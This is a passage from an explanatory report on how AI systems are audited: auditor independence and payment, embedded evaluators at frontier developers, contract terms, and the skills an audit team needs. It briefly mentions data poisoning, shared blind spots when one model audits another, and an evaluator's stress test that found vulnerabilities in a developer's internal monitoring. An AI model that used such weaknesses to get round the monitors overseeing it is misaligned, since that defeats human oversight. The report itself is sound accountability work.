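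The auditors then collect the engineers' records and may write any that are missing. The records for this booth show that about 78 per cent of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger. In the testing stage, the auditors try to provoke the failures on their list. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The company might add more varied faces to the training data and leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on.

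An outsider who tested the finished booth could discover that it did not respond to some customers, but would struggle to say why and could not change the default setting. In the paper's other example, a tool for predicting child abuse, the internal audit might lead the company to cancel the project.

Both examples are invented, so they show how the procedure works but not whether companies that follow it release safer products. Raji and colleagues also concede that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and that their work can turn into reputation management. Internal auditors can stop a launch only if their managers let them. Timnit Gebru, a co-author of both this method and Gender Shades, left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper criticising large language models.

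### Objections to compulsory outside audits

Outside audits cost money, which is hardest on small companies. One study cited in *Outsider Oversight* found that publicly traded American companies spent an average of $2.2 million to comply with the financial reporting requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A new company selling a hiring tool could hardly afford that. Regulators in other industries save money by choosing whom to inspect, often after a complaint or a sign of high risk. Complaints can be a useful guide, as in one study where complaints about nursing homes predicted their performance at later inspections.

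Raji and colleagues suggest a national system for reporting AI incidents, which could help auditors decide what to investigate. The reports would need some correction for underreporting, since people in low-income and minority areas are less likely to complain to city hotlines about the state of their streets. Auditors can also save money by asking narrower questions. It costs less to find out whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act than whether it is "biased".

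A harder objection is that auditors do not yet agree on how to audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) warns that quality will vary from one audit to the next and that auditors may be liable for false assurance. Much older kinds of inspection have the same problem. In one study that *Outsider Oversight* cites, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial then found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Internal audits also rely on immature methods, so the problem is more a reason to limit what auditors may conclude, and perhaps to postpone heavy penalties, than to leave companies to check themselves.

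Companies also worry about trade secrets. Yet every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed in other industries gives auditors some access to confidential information, and an auditor does not always need a copy of the model. NIST, for example, has companies run their own face-recognition models for its tests through a controlled connection. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a summary of its decision on a medical device, with limited data and no confidential material. These precedents are a good answer to the objection for a hiring tool but a weaker one for a frontier model, because a thief could do much more damage with a stolen frontier model, and an auditor who holds such material needs security comparable to the developer's.

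The last objection is that a weak audit can be worse than none. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" to describe inadequate audits that give false assurance that a company complies with norms and laws. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* goes further, arguing that fairness audits today mainly make systems look legitimate.

The DNA laboratories show how this can happen. All five reports that Jin and colleagues read could pass as compliant with the national standard, partly because it required laboratories to "address" or "consider" important matters but set no minimum amount of testing. In one federal case, the court treated a program's compliance with such standards as a reason to admit its results. The creators of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, reported in 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 criminal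 cases, so a vague standard can affect many defendants.

The laboratories had tested the software themselves, so their reports do not support self-assessment. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing" and that external auditing is better but needs credible standards. The objection has force against a law that requires an audit without specifying what the auditor must test. Such a law could leave people worse off, because a judge or a buyer who sees a pass may stop asking questions. The objection is much weaker against researchers and journalists who work without the company's permission, since they issue no certificate for it to display, although Clearview still used the ACLU's name.

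### Nine kinds of outsider

People who design audits often neglect the question of who should conduct them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits of how the parts of an AI system interact with one another, other systems and their surroundings. Over half the documents did not specify an auditor's role. Most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and nearly three quarters took an internal approach.

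The review came out in August 2026, but its database searches date from November 2024 and cover only this kind of audit. About two thirds of the documents also propose or discuss an audit method instead of applying an existing one. The figures therefore cannot show what share of all AI audits are independent, but *Can AI be Auditable?* states that most are internal and that the public does not always hear about them.

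A buyer or regulator can choose from many kinds of outsiders. The table shows the usual arrangements, which a particular contract or law can change.

| Kind of outsider | What it can usually see | What it is good at | Who usually pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Records, staff and controls that the client opens to it | Checking whether a large organisation follows its own procedures | The auditee | PwC's compliance monitoring, outside AI |
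| Specialist audit firm | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes including code and data | Testing one system closely for error or bias | The auditee | ORCAA's audit of HireVue |
| Certification body | Technical documents, and sometimes the product itself | Checking many similar products against a fixed standard | The company that wants the certificate | Organic food certifiers in the United States |
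| Non-profit evaluator | Public models, and unreleased ones if the developer agrees | Devising tests for new and dangerous abilities | Mostly donors | METR's tests of frontier models |
| University | The public product, and any data that a company or a law provides | Developing methods and publishing them in full | Universities and research funders | The YouTube recommendation audit |
| Journalists | Public products, official records and people with a story to tell | Uncovering hidden systems and getting attention | Publishers and donors | *WIRED*'s work on Rotterdam's welfare algorithm |
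| Civil society group | Public products, complaints, and data that users donate | Connecting a fault with a legal right and pressing for a remedy | Donors and members | Fair-housing groups' settlement with Facebook |
| Government institute | Unreleased models, by agreement or under a legal power | Tests that involve national security | Taxpayers | The UK AI Security Institute |
| Affected communities | What the system does to them | Noticing harms that nobody thought to measure | Usually nobody | Twitter users who tested photo cropping |

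Accounting firms can send large teams into large companies, but they developed their methods for systems that change slowly. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) makes this criticism of audits of big online platforms in the EU. The audits varied widely in approach and lacked good ways to assess how an algorithm behaves as people use it. Clients can also limit what a firm sees. An analysis of PwC's monitoring work found that the firm had missed several major violations, partly because the client's managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

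Specialist firms usually know the technology better, but they depend on the contract in the same way. ORCAA, for example, reviewed HireVue's documentation for only one of its candidate assessments and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models.

Notified bodies in the EU will have stronger rights. Under the AI Act, they can examine the training data, test the system and, on request, see the trained model, as Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) explain in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*. But the Act lets the providers of most high-risk systems do the check themselves. It also gives academic researchers and civil society groups no comparable access, a gap that Hartmann and colleagues want the EU to close.

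Outsiders with no contract can still audit a platform by creating automated accounts that behave like particular users, or by recruiting real users, and recording what the platform shows them. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok's advertising and its profiling of minors, describes both techniques. It notes that such audits can check the official reports that EU law requires, but that their results can be hard to reproduce and may soon go out of date.

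How much these outsiders can prove varies. Researchers who studied an algorithm at Austria's public employment service had only documents, which they could not verify. But in Rotterdam, *WIRED*'s journalists could change the settings of a model that the city had used to look for welfare fraud, and they knew what it was trained to predict. The system often wrongly marked immigrants as fraudsters.

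Companies can also block outsiders. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and legal threats stopped the German group AlgorithmWatch from auditing Instagram. Civil society groups can sometimes gain access through litigation, as the ACLU and several fair-housing organisations did when a court settlement gave them access to Facebook's advertising system. Repeated outside audits later showed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after announcing that it would stop.

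Government institutes can handle secret information and don't depend on fees from the companies they assess, but they have limited staff and can overlook the same problems as the industry. NIST, for example, was late to start making demographic comparisons. The Food and Drug Administration has largely relied on companies' own tests, run on limited past data, to assess medical devices that use AI.

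Affected people know what happened to them, but often cannot obtain the evidence to prove it or describe the fault in terms an engineer will recognise. They can still do more than researchers sometimes assume. In about 40 per cent of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, users of the system had a leading role, reporting the faults they met.

### Who should do which part

The vendor's staff should test every version of the hospital's ranking tool before release and keep records that an outsider can check. Nurses and other past applicants should help decide what the outside auditor will measure before the audit begins. A specialist firm can then rerun the tests on the hospital's old applications, which journalists and researchers would have trouble obtaining. An accounting firm is a sensible choice for checking whether recruiters read the applications as hospital policy requires.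 A certification body could save other hospitals from repeating the technical work if a strict enough standard exists. Researchers or reporters can send in matched applications without asking the vendor, which reduces the hospital's dependence on paid assessors.

Secrecy affects who can test a frontier model early. The developer's safety staff can test it from its first versions. A government institute is best suited to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, since publishing the details could be dangerous. Non-profit evaluators and specialist firms can check the developer's other claims before release, if the developer gives them access and enough time. Doctors, parents, reporters and ordinary users will find further harms once the model is in use, so they need a way to report those harms and get a reply.

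## How to appoint and pay an assessor who stays independent

The firm that tests the hospital's ranking tool may have all the right skills and still assess it too leniently. Whether it does depends a good deal on who chooses the firm, pays it, and can replace it the following year, which is usually the company being examined.

### How leniency wins business

Suppose the vendor wants an audit report to show to hospitals and asks two firms for a price. The first quotes $60,000 to run 5,000 old applications through the software, and last year it failed another company's product. The second quotes $25,000 to work from the vendor's own test results, and it has never failed a product. The vendor can choose the second firm without saying what result it wants. After losing the job, the first firm may conclude that strict audits lose business.

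The pressure continues once a firm has the contract. If the cheaper firm hopes to keep this client for five years, a failing report in the first year puts $100,000 of later fees at risk, while a generous one costs it nothing unless somebody repeats the test. The firm can be generous without falsifying anything. The ranking tool's ratio of 0.75 between women's and men's selection rates fails a four-fifths requirement. The firm might agree to leave out late applications, or to count a telephone call as an interview. It could defend either choice, and either could raise the ratio to 0.81, which passes.

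An audit firm's concern for its reputation gives it a reason to be strict, but only if readers can tell a strict audit from a lenient one, and few readers of AI audits can.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best test of a remedy comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, and most of them hire and pay a private firm to do it. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify a firm for false reports. Even under these rules, some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000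 rupees for an audit on average, while the required readings cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study.

The researchers and the regulator randomly chose about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose or dismiss its auditor. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees an audit from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured against these repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

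Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about four fifths. The factories then reduced their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the heaviest penalties.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come simply from honest firms replacing dishonest ones, which suggests that finding auditors of good character is not enough.

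The experiment tested the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed, although weaker evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody re-checks the readings, a factory can still bribe a well-paid auditor. Re-checks do little while auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win the next job. Random assignment achieves nothing if the fee is too low to pay for the tests.

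### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but a bias audit of a hiring tool seems similar enough to a pollution reading for the method to work. Two teams using the same applications and counting rules should get the same ratio, so a regulator could have a second team repeat one audit in five. The regulator could also look for suspicious patterns across all the reports without re-testing anything. In Gujarat, the false readings clustered just below the legal limit, and a regulator who received forty audits of hiring tools with ratios of 0.80 or 0.81 would have reason to worry.

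Audits of frontier models are a harder case. Much of the work requires judgement, for instance about whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, and two honest teams may disagree. Gujarat also had dozens of certified firms to choose from at random. With three or four capable evaluators in the world for a given risk, a lottery might assign a developer to a team that doesn't understand its systems. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a compromise proposed by the frontier developer Anthropic, in which somebody would rate evaluators and assign them to developers to prevent "evaluator shopping".

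In the Gujarat experiment, the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, which is why truthful reports had an effect. The experiment showed that auditors behave better when factories don't pay them, but the money in the central pool was raised by the researchers for the study. Whether an industry would tolerate a levy to fund such a pool remains untested.

### What financial audit learned from Enron

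The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts from its investors. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and some of their former colleagues had gone to work for Enron. An audit partner who challenged the accounts would have risked losing both sources of income. Andersen destroyed Enron documents as the scandal broke, and the scandal put the firm out of business.

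Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It bars auditors from selling certain services, such as bookkeeping and designing financial information systems, to the public companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, must appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. The partner in charge must hand over to a colleague after five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or bar them. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Companies fund it through a compulsory fee.

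Duflo and colleagues recount that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, testified in favour of making companies change audit firms at intervals. The Act only makes them change partners within the firm. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally altered the incentives this creates.

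The limit on consulting is the easiest safeguard to apply to AI. A firm that helped the vendor design its fairness controls should not then audit them, because it would be judging its own work and would have consulting income to protect. Where the vendor has independent directors, having them appoint the auditor is also cheap and sensible. Rotation deserves less confidence, because more than a quarter of the audits in Gujarat were false even though auditors were rotated. It is also more disruptive where expertise is scarce, since the new auditor will spend months learning what the previous one knew. Brundage and colleagues want a public body to inspect the auditors of frontier AI, and the re-checks in Gujarat support letting such a body repeat tests as well as read files.

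### Who should pay

Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on those they audit. All the available models have problems.

| Who pays | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The auditee | It needs no new institution, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost | The auditor needs the client's goodwill |
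| The industry, through a pooled levy | No single company can withhold the fee | It needs a legal duty or near-universal agreement, and somebody to run the pool |
| An insurer | The insurer loses money if the auditor overlooks a fault | It cares only about harms that lead to claims |
| A regulator | It can assign auditors and act on what they find | Its budget and priorities depend on politicians |
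| Philanthropic donors | The auditee has no hold over the fee | There is little money, and donors may have interests of their own |

A levy is probably the best way to fund audits of products like hiring tools. Suppose 60 vendors sell them and a proper audit costs $60,000. Auditing every vendor would cost $3.6 million a year, and repeating the main tests for 12 of them, at $20,000 each, would add $240,000. The levy would average $64,000 per vendor, including $4,000 for the re-checks, and could be lower for small vendors. Gujarat's experience suggests that the re-checks would be worth the cost.

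Insurance suits harms that end in large, provable claims, such as a software failure that shuts down a factory. It would do little for the nurse whom the ranking tool marked down, since she will probably never find out or sue. Insurers also don't yet know which AI risks they can exclude from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle this.

Donors pay for much of the independent work on frontier models. METR, a non-profit that tests such models, relies on donations, although AI companies have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they meter use. AVERI, a newer non-profit run by Miles Brundage, took no payment for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives. Refusing executives' money is wise because a donation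 from a company's founder can influence an auditor almost as much as a fee.

Much larger amounts of commercial money are now going into evaluation. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would evaluate its models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture earns part of its income by helping businesses adopt AI. This gives it useful knowledge of how customers use the models, but it also raises the question Enron's investors should have asked about how much an auditor earns from work other than auditing.

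The hospital can choose and pay the auditor itself without waiting for a levy, and make the vendor's cooperation a condition of buying the tool. It should do this before it signs, because once it has bought the tool, it will also want the tool to pass. Several hospitals could share the cost.

### Grading independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an auditor's independence on three separate scales, each from 0 to 3, instead of using the usual labels of independent or not. The scheme is designed for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with limited supervision, and for audits in which another AI system does some of the checking.

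*Principal independence* concerns who controls the auditor. Self-review scores 0, review by a second team in the same reporting line scores 1, and review by a separate organisation that the auditee pays scores 2. An audit scores 3 only if someone other than the auditee appoints and pays the auditor, and the auditor has enforceable rights of access. Most outside audits of algorithms today would score 2.

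*Substrate independence* concerns whether the auditor and auditee share technology, such as the underlying model and the software around it. If an auditor uses one version of a model to check another, both may miss the same faults. If each version misses a given fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss it is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10 per cent, that chance is 1 per cent if the misses are uncorrelated and 5.5 per cent if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 1, it is the full 10 per cent, because the second check catches nothing that the first missed.

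Adding more checkers of the same kind helps less than one would hope, because a panel of *n* checkers with correlation ρ between them is equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, nine checkers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine language models from seven families, acting as judges, gave the equivalent of roughly two independent votes.

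*Evidence independence* concerns who could have altered the records. An agent's own account of its actions scores 0, and logs that its provider controls score 1. Higher grades require technical protection, first against tampering with existing records and then against fabricating them.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor whom a regulator appoints and pays, but who relies entirely on the provider's logs, gets a 1. The overall grade hides the difference between an audit with one weakness and an audit with three, so a reader should ask for all three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would reveal only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. They assumed the values for the shared blind spots and for the team's willingness to report, so the figure illustrates their argument and does not measure any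 real audit. They acknowledge that a high grade provides only "well-attested irrelevance" if the audit is badly designed.

Even so, the scheme covers a kind of dependence that rules about fees and shareholdings do not. A scrupulous, financially independent audit firm may still do most of its checking with the auditee's own model.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed that they embed outside evaluators among their staff, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the evaluators would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Under the same terms, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive,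 legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

The case for embedding evaluators is that some things are visible only from inside a company. Anthropic argues that embedded evaluators can watch a model take shape in training, follow the decisions about its release, and talk directly to employees. An outsider who gets a finished model for two weeks can do none of that. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, criticizes Amodei's plan but gives one of the better arguments for it. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

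Chiodo worries that the auditors will then get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gujarat offers no reassurance here, because its auditors spent about a day at each factory three times a year and had little time to make friends, unlike Andersen's staff at Enron.

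METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the standards for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. The second objection is stronger because METR could move offices or reassign people with close friends at Anthropic, but only a law or a binding contract can stop a company from revoking its evaluators' access. In October, Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

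### What the companies have put in place

Anthropic gave the evaluator METR employee-like access. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), says that six METR researchers received company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as evaluators, and states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

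METR had already reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under older terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). But that review drew only on the company's internal version of the report, so METR had less confidential information to reveal.

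Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free tokens. It published its conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

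Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. That is a fair reason from a safety point of view, and also for a company that only wanted to stay ahead of its competitors. Edwards had predicted this when she told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the longer-term objection that nobody can develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

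Still, the public learned things it would not otherwise have known. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, the company said it was plausible that it had passed that factor, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

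A captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet about that threshold. But one polite disagreement in the first few months is limited evidence, and friendships take longer than that to form. A company can also share a private report without embedding the evaluator, so embedding doesn't deserve all the credit. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposed scale, METR would fall short of the top grade for principal independence because it has no enforceable right to stay. It may also have a substrate problem, because it used the free tokens mostly for data analysis, which presumably means that Anthropic's models helped to analyse Anthropic's data.

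METR ran a pilot exercise to stress-test OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, as Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported in October. According to The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both embed outside evaluators and pay for the work.

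Embedding evaluators in the organisation they assess seems worthwhile as long as outsiders also assess it. A second organisation that has never been embedded there could review the embedded team's draft, and the evaluators could bring in new people every year or so.

### What to write into the contract

In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Some signatories work for evaluators who would benefit from these conditions, but most of the terms would work for a hospital as well as a frontier developer. The table combines the terms with lessons from Gujarat and Enron.

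| Subject | What the contract should provide |
|---|---|
| Appointment | The buyer, a regulator or independent directors choose the assessor. The auditee discloses any other audit it began and stopped. |
| Fee | A fixed sum covers the planned tests and does not depend on the findings. |
| Duration | The assessor serves a fixed term. The auditee can end it early only for listed reasons, which it must publish or send to the regulator. |
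| Other business | The assessor owns no shares in the auditee and sells it nothing else of significance. |
| People | Staff disclose past jobs and close friendships at the auditee, and wait a year before joining it. |
| Conclusions | The auditee can correct errors of fact and attach a reply. The assessor decides the wording. |
| Redactions | The auditee can redact only for listed reasons and by a deadline. The assessor can describe the kind of evidence that is missing and whether a conclusion rests on it. |
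| Escalation | The assessor can take a concern straight to the auditee's board. |
| Retaliation | The auditee will not sue over reasonable methods or unwelcome findings, and still owes the fee. |
| Re-checks | The assessor keeps its data and code so that another firm can repeat a sample of the tests. |
| AI tools | The assessor names the models it used. A person, or a model from another family, repeats the most important checks. |

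The fee clause can be short: "The client will pay 80 per cent of the fee on signature and the rest on delivery of the report, whatever the report concludes." This has a precedent in finance. In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment for their ratings up front.

The redaction clause needs the most care, because the parties will argue about it when they are least willing to compromise. They should name an arbiter in advance, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, who can read the disputed passage and rule within two weeks. The contract should also set an expiry date for each redaction, which the auditee can extend only by giving reasons, since most commercial secrets in AI soon lose their value.

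A small audit firm may lack the bargaining power to get all of this from a large client. It can still insist on the right to print the contract's main terms at the front of its report, so that the hospital's managers can see who chose the firm, who paid it, and what the vendor was allowed to cut.

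## The skills an audit team needs

Finding the faults in an AI system takes several kinds of training, even if the auditor is free to report them all. Environmental impact assessments also need a range of specialists, because no one person is expected to have all the skills. Data & Society lists wildlife biologists, archaeologists, architectural historians, ethnographers and chemists among the people who work on these assessments.

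No profession yet trains people in all the skills an AI audit needs. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, writes that the state's new audit law "describes a profession that does not exist". According to *Can AI be Auditable?*, AI auditors should understand statistics, data science, software engineering, business processes, corporate governance, law and AI's effects on society. Anyone claiming expertise in all of these fields would probably be mediocre in most of them, so a client has to judge the team as a whole. California's SB 813 also calls for collective competence.

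### The fault that each skill catches

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses software to suggest how soon a doctor should see each patient, based on the triage nurse's notes and the patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure. The vendor reports that the tool identifies 96 per cent of urgent cases.

When a vendor reports the accuracy of a diagnostic tool, a machine-learning specialist would ask which patient records were used to test it. Old records often contain entries that staff made after the doctor's examination, such as an order for a scan. If the tool used those entries during testing, its results were partly based on the doctor's conclusions, and it will do worse with new patients, who have no such entries yet. Specialists call this leakage. A lawyer or an accountant could read the vendor's report closely and miss it.

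A statistician would check the results for small groups. Even if the tool missed none of the 50 urgent cases among patients over 85, the test could not show that these patients are as safe as everyone else, for whom the tool misses 4 per cent of urgent cases. A tool that misses 6 per cent of urgent cases among the oldest patients would still miss none out of 50 about one time in twenty.

Sometimes the model is sound and the fault lies in the software around it. An engineer would check what happens if the records system sends a temperature in Fahrenheit when the tool expects Celsius, or if a reading arrives late and the tool treats the blank as normal. The team also needs a separate security specialist. Brundage and colleagues warn of a gap between conventional security testing, which looks for ways to steal data, and checks for data poisoning, an attack on AI systems in which somebody slips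 misleading examples into the training data. If one firm tests the network and another tests the model, each may assume that the other has checked the training data.

An emergency doctor knows that beta blockers, a common heart medicine, can keep a patient's pulse normal even during heavy bleeding. A tool that treats a normal pulse as a good sign may leave that patient in the waiting room. For the hiring tool, a ward manager would know that agency nurses can work a dozen short jobs in a year, which software might treat as a sign of unreliability. Davis and colleagues found that experts in the field of use had a significant role in only 44.8 per cent of the documents they reviewed. Auditors called on these experts to set expectations at the start or to interpret results that needed judgement.

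An audit team without a lawyer may recommend an illegal fix. For example, an engineer who finds that a hiring tool selects too few women might suggest a lower cut-off score for them, but the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for men and women in employment tests.

Audit method is a skill too, and good engineers may lack it. They may test whatever the vendor gives them, while an experienced auditor asks who chose the sample of records and whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the results. The auditor also asks which version of the tool the emergency department uses, because the vendor may have supplied a newer one for the audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier models to make the same check, and to set their questions and criteria before seeing any results.

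A social researcher may find faults that the data don't reveal. For example, nurses may have learned that typing "chest pain" moves a patient up the list, and do it for anyone they are worried about. In the logs, the tool would look accurate and chest pain would look unusually common. A researcher who spent two night shifts in the department would probably hear about the practice, provided the nurses trusted her not to report them.

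Factory audits suggest that auditors can leave many problems unrecorded. ISEAL's *‘Good intentions are not enough’*, an account of a workshop for auditors, cites an analysis of supplier audits by Business for Social Responsibility, the consultancy that assessed Facebook's effects in Myanmar. Of the 235,000 faults that auditors recorded over three years, only 935, or about 4 in every 1,000, were specific to gender. Nobody knows the true number, but this looks too low for supply chains that employ so many women. Few workers will describe harassment to a stranger while their manager is in the room. Data & Society proposes bringing affected people into the assessment and paying them for their expertise.

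### Chiodo's rule

Maurice Chiodo, who criticised Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators, told Krywko in September 2026 that an audit team's expertise must match each role on the development team, and that auditors cannot audit a role that has no counterpart on their own team.

The rule makes most sense for decisions that are poorly documented. Someone who has cleaned training data professionally knows which shortcuts people take before a deadline and will ask about them. A generalist is more likely to accept the written procedure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also expects auditors to have technical qualifications equivalent to those of the subject experts. Its auditors must then learn the developer's architecture, methods and standards, so even an outsider with exactly the right expertise needs a long engagement.

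An audit team with one person for each of the developer's technical roles would be expensive. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's research speed-up took about 27.5 person-weeks. If a frontier developer has 25 distinct technical roles, which may be a low guess, such a team would need 275 person-weeks over the same period, ten times as many.

Qualified people are also scarce. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, who says that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related questions about a company's internal governance. Many of these experts own shares in frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor with no direct stake in the company. This compromise seems reasonable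 because nobody else has their knowledge, as long as the auditors identify them in the report.

Chiodo's rule is too strict when outsiders only need to measure a result. The engineers who repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat did not need to know how to run a textile plant, and the Gender Shades researchers did not need a counterpart to the engineers who built the products they tested. Auditors need a counterpart when they want to judge how the developer reached a decision or explain why a fault occurred.

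The rule also doesn't cover skills that the developer lacks. If the triage vendor employs nine engineers and a salesman, an audit team that mirrors its staff will have no nurse. Gender Shades shows what an extra discipline can add. Data & Society traces its method to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on intersectionality, the idea that a Black woman can face a disadvantage that neither Black men nor white women face. The researchers therefore tested combinations of sex and skin type, which is where they found the worst errors. The systems they tested included ones from IBM and Microsoft, which had plenty of engineers. Chiodo may well accept such additions, since his rule, as Krywko reports it, sets a minimum.

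A client with a limited budget could list the developer's decisions that might do the most harm, find a specialist suited to each, and then add any expertise the developer's staff lack. The team will still lack some expertise, and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) says the audit report should state how this limits its conclusions.

### A team for the triage tool

The audit of the triage tool needs about 70 working days, although only the lead auditor is busy throughout. The days in the table are rough guesses for a single hospital.

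| Member | Days | Question to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | 20 | Did we test the version that the department uses, on records that we chose? |
| Statistician with machine-learning experience | 15 | How many urgent patients does the tool rank too low, and in which groups? |
| Software and security engineer | 10 | What does the tool do when a reading is missing, late or in the wrong unit? |
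| Emergency doctor from another hospital | 6 | Which of the wrongly ranked patients would have come to harm by waiting? |
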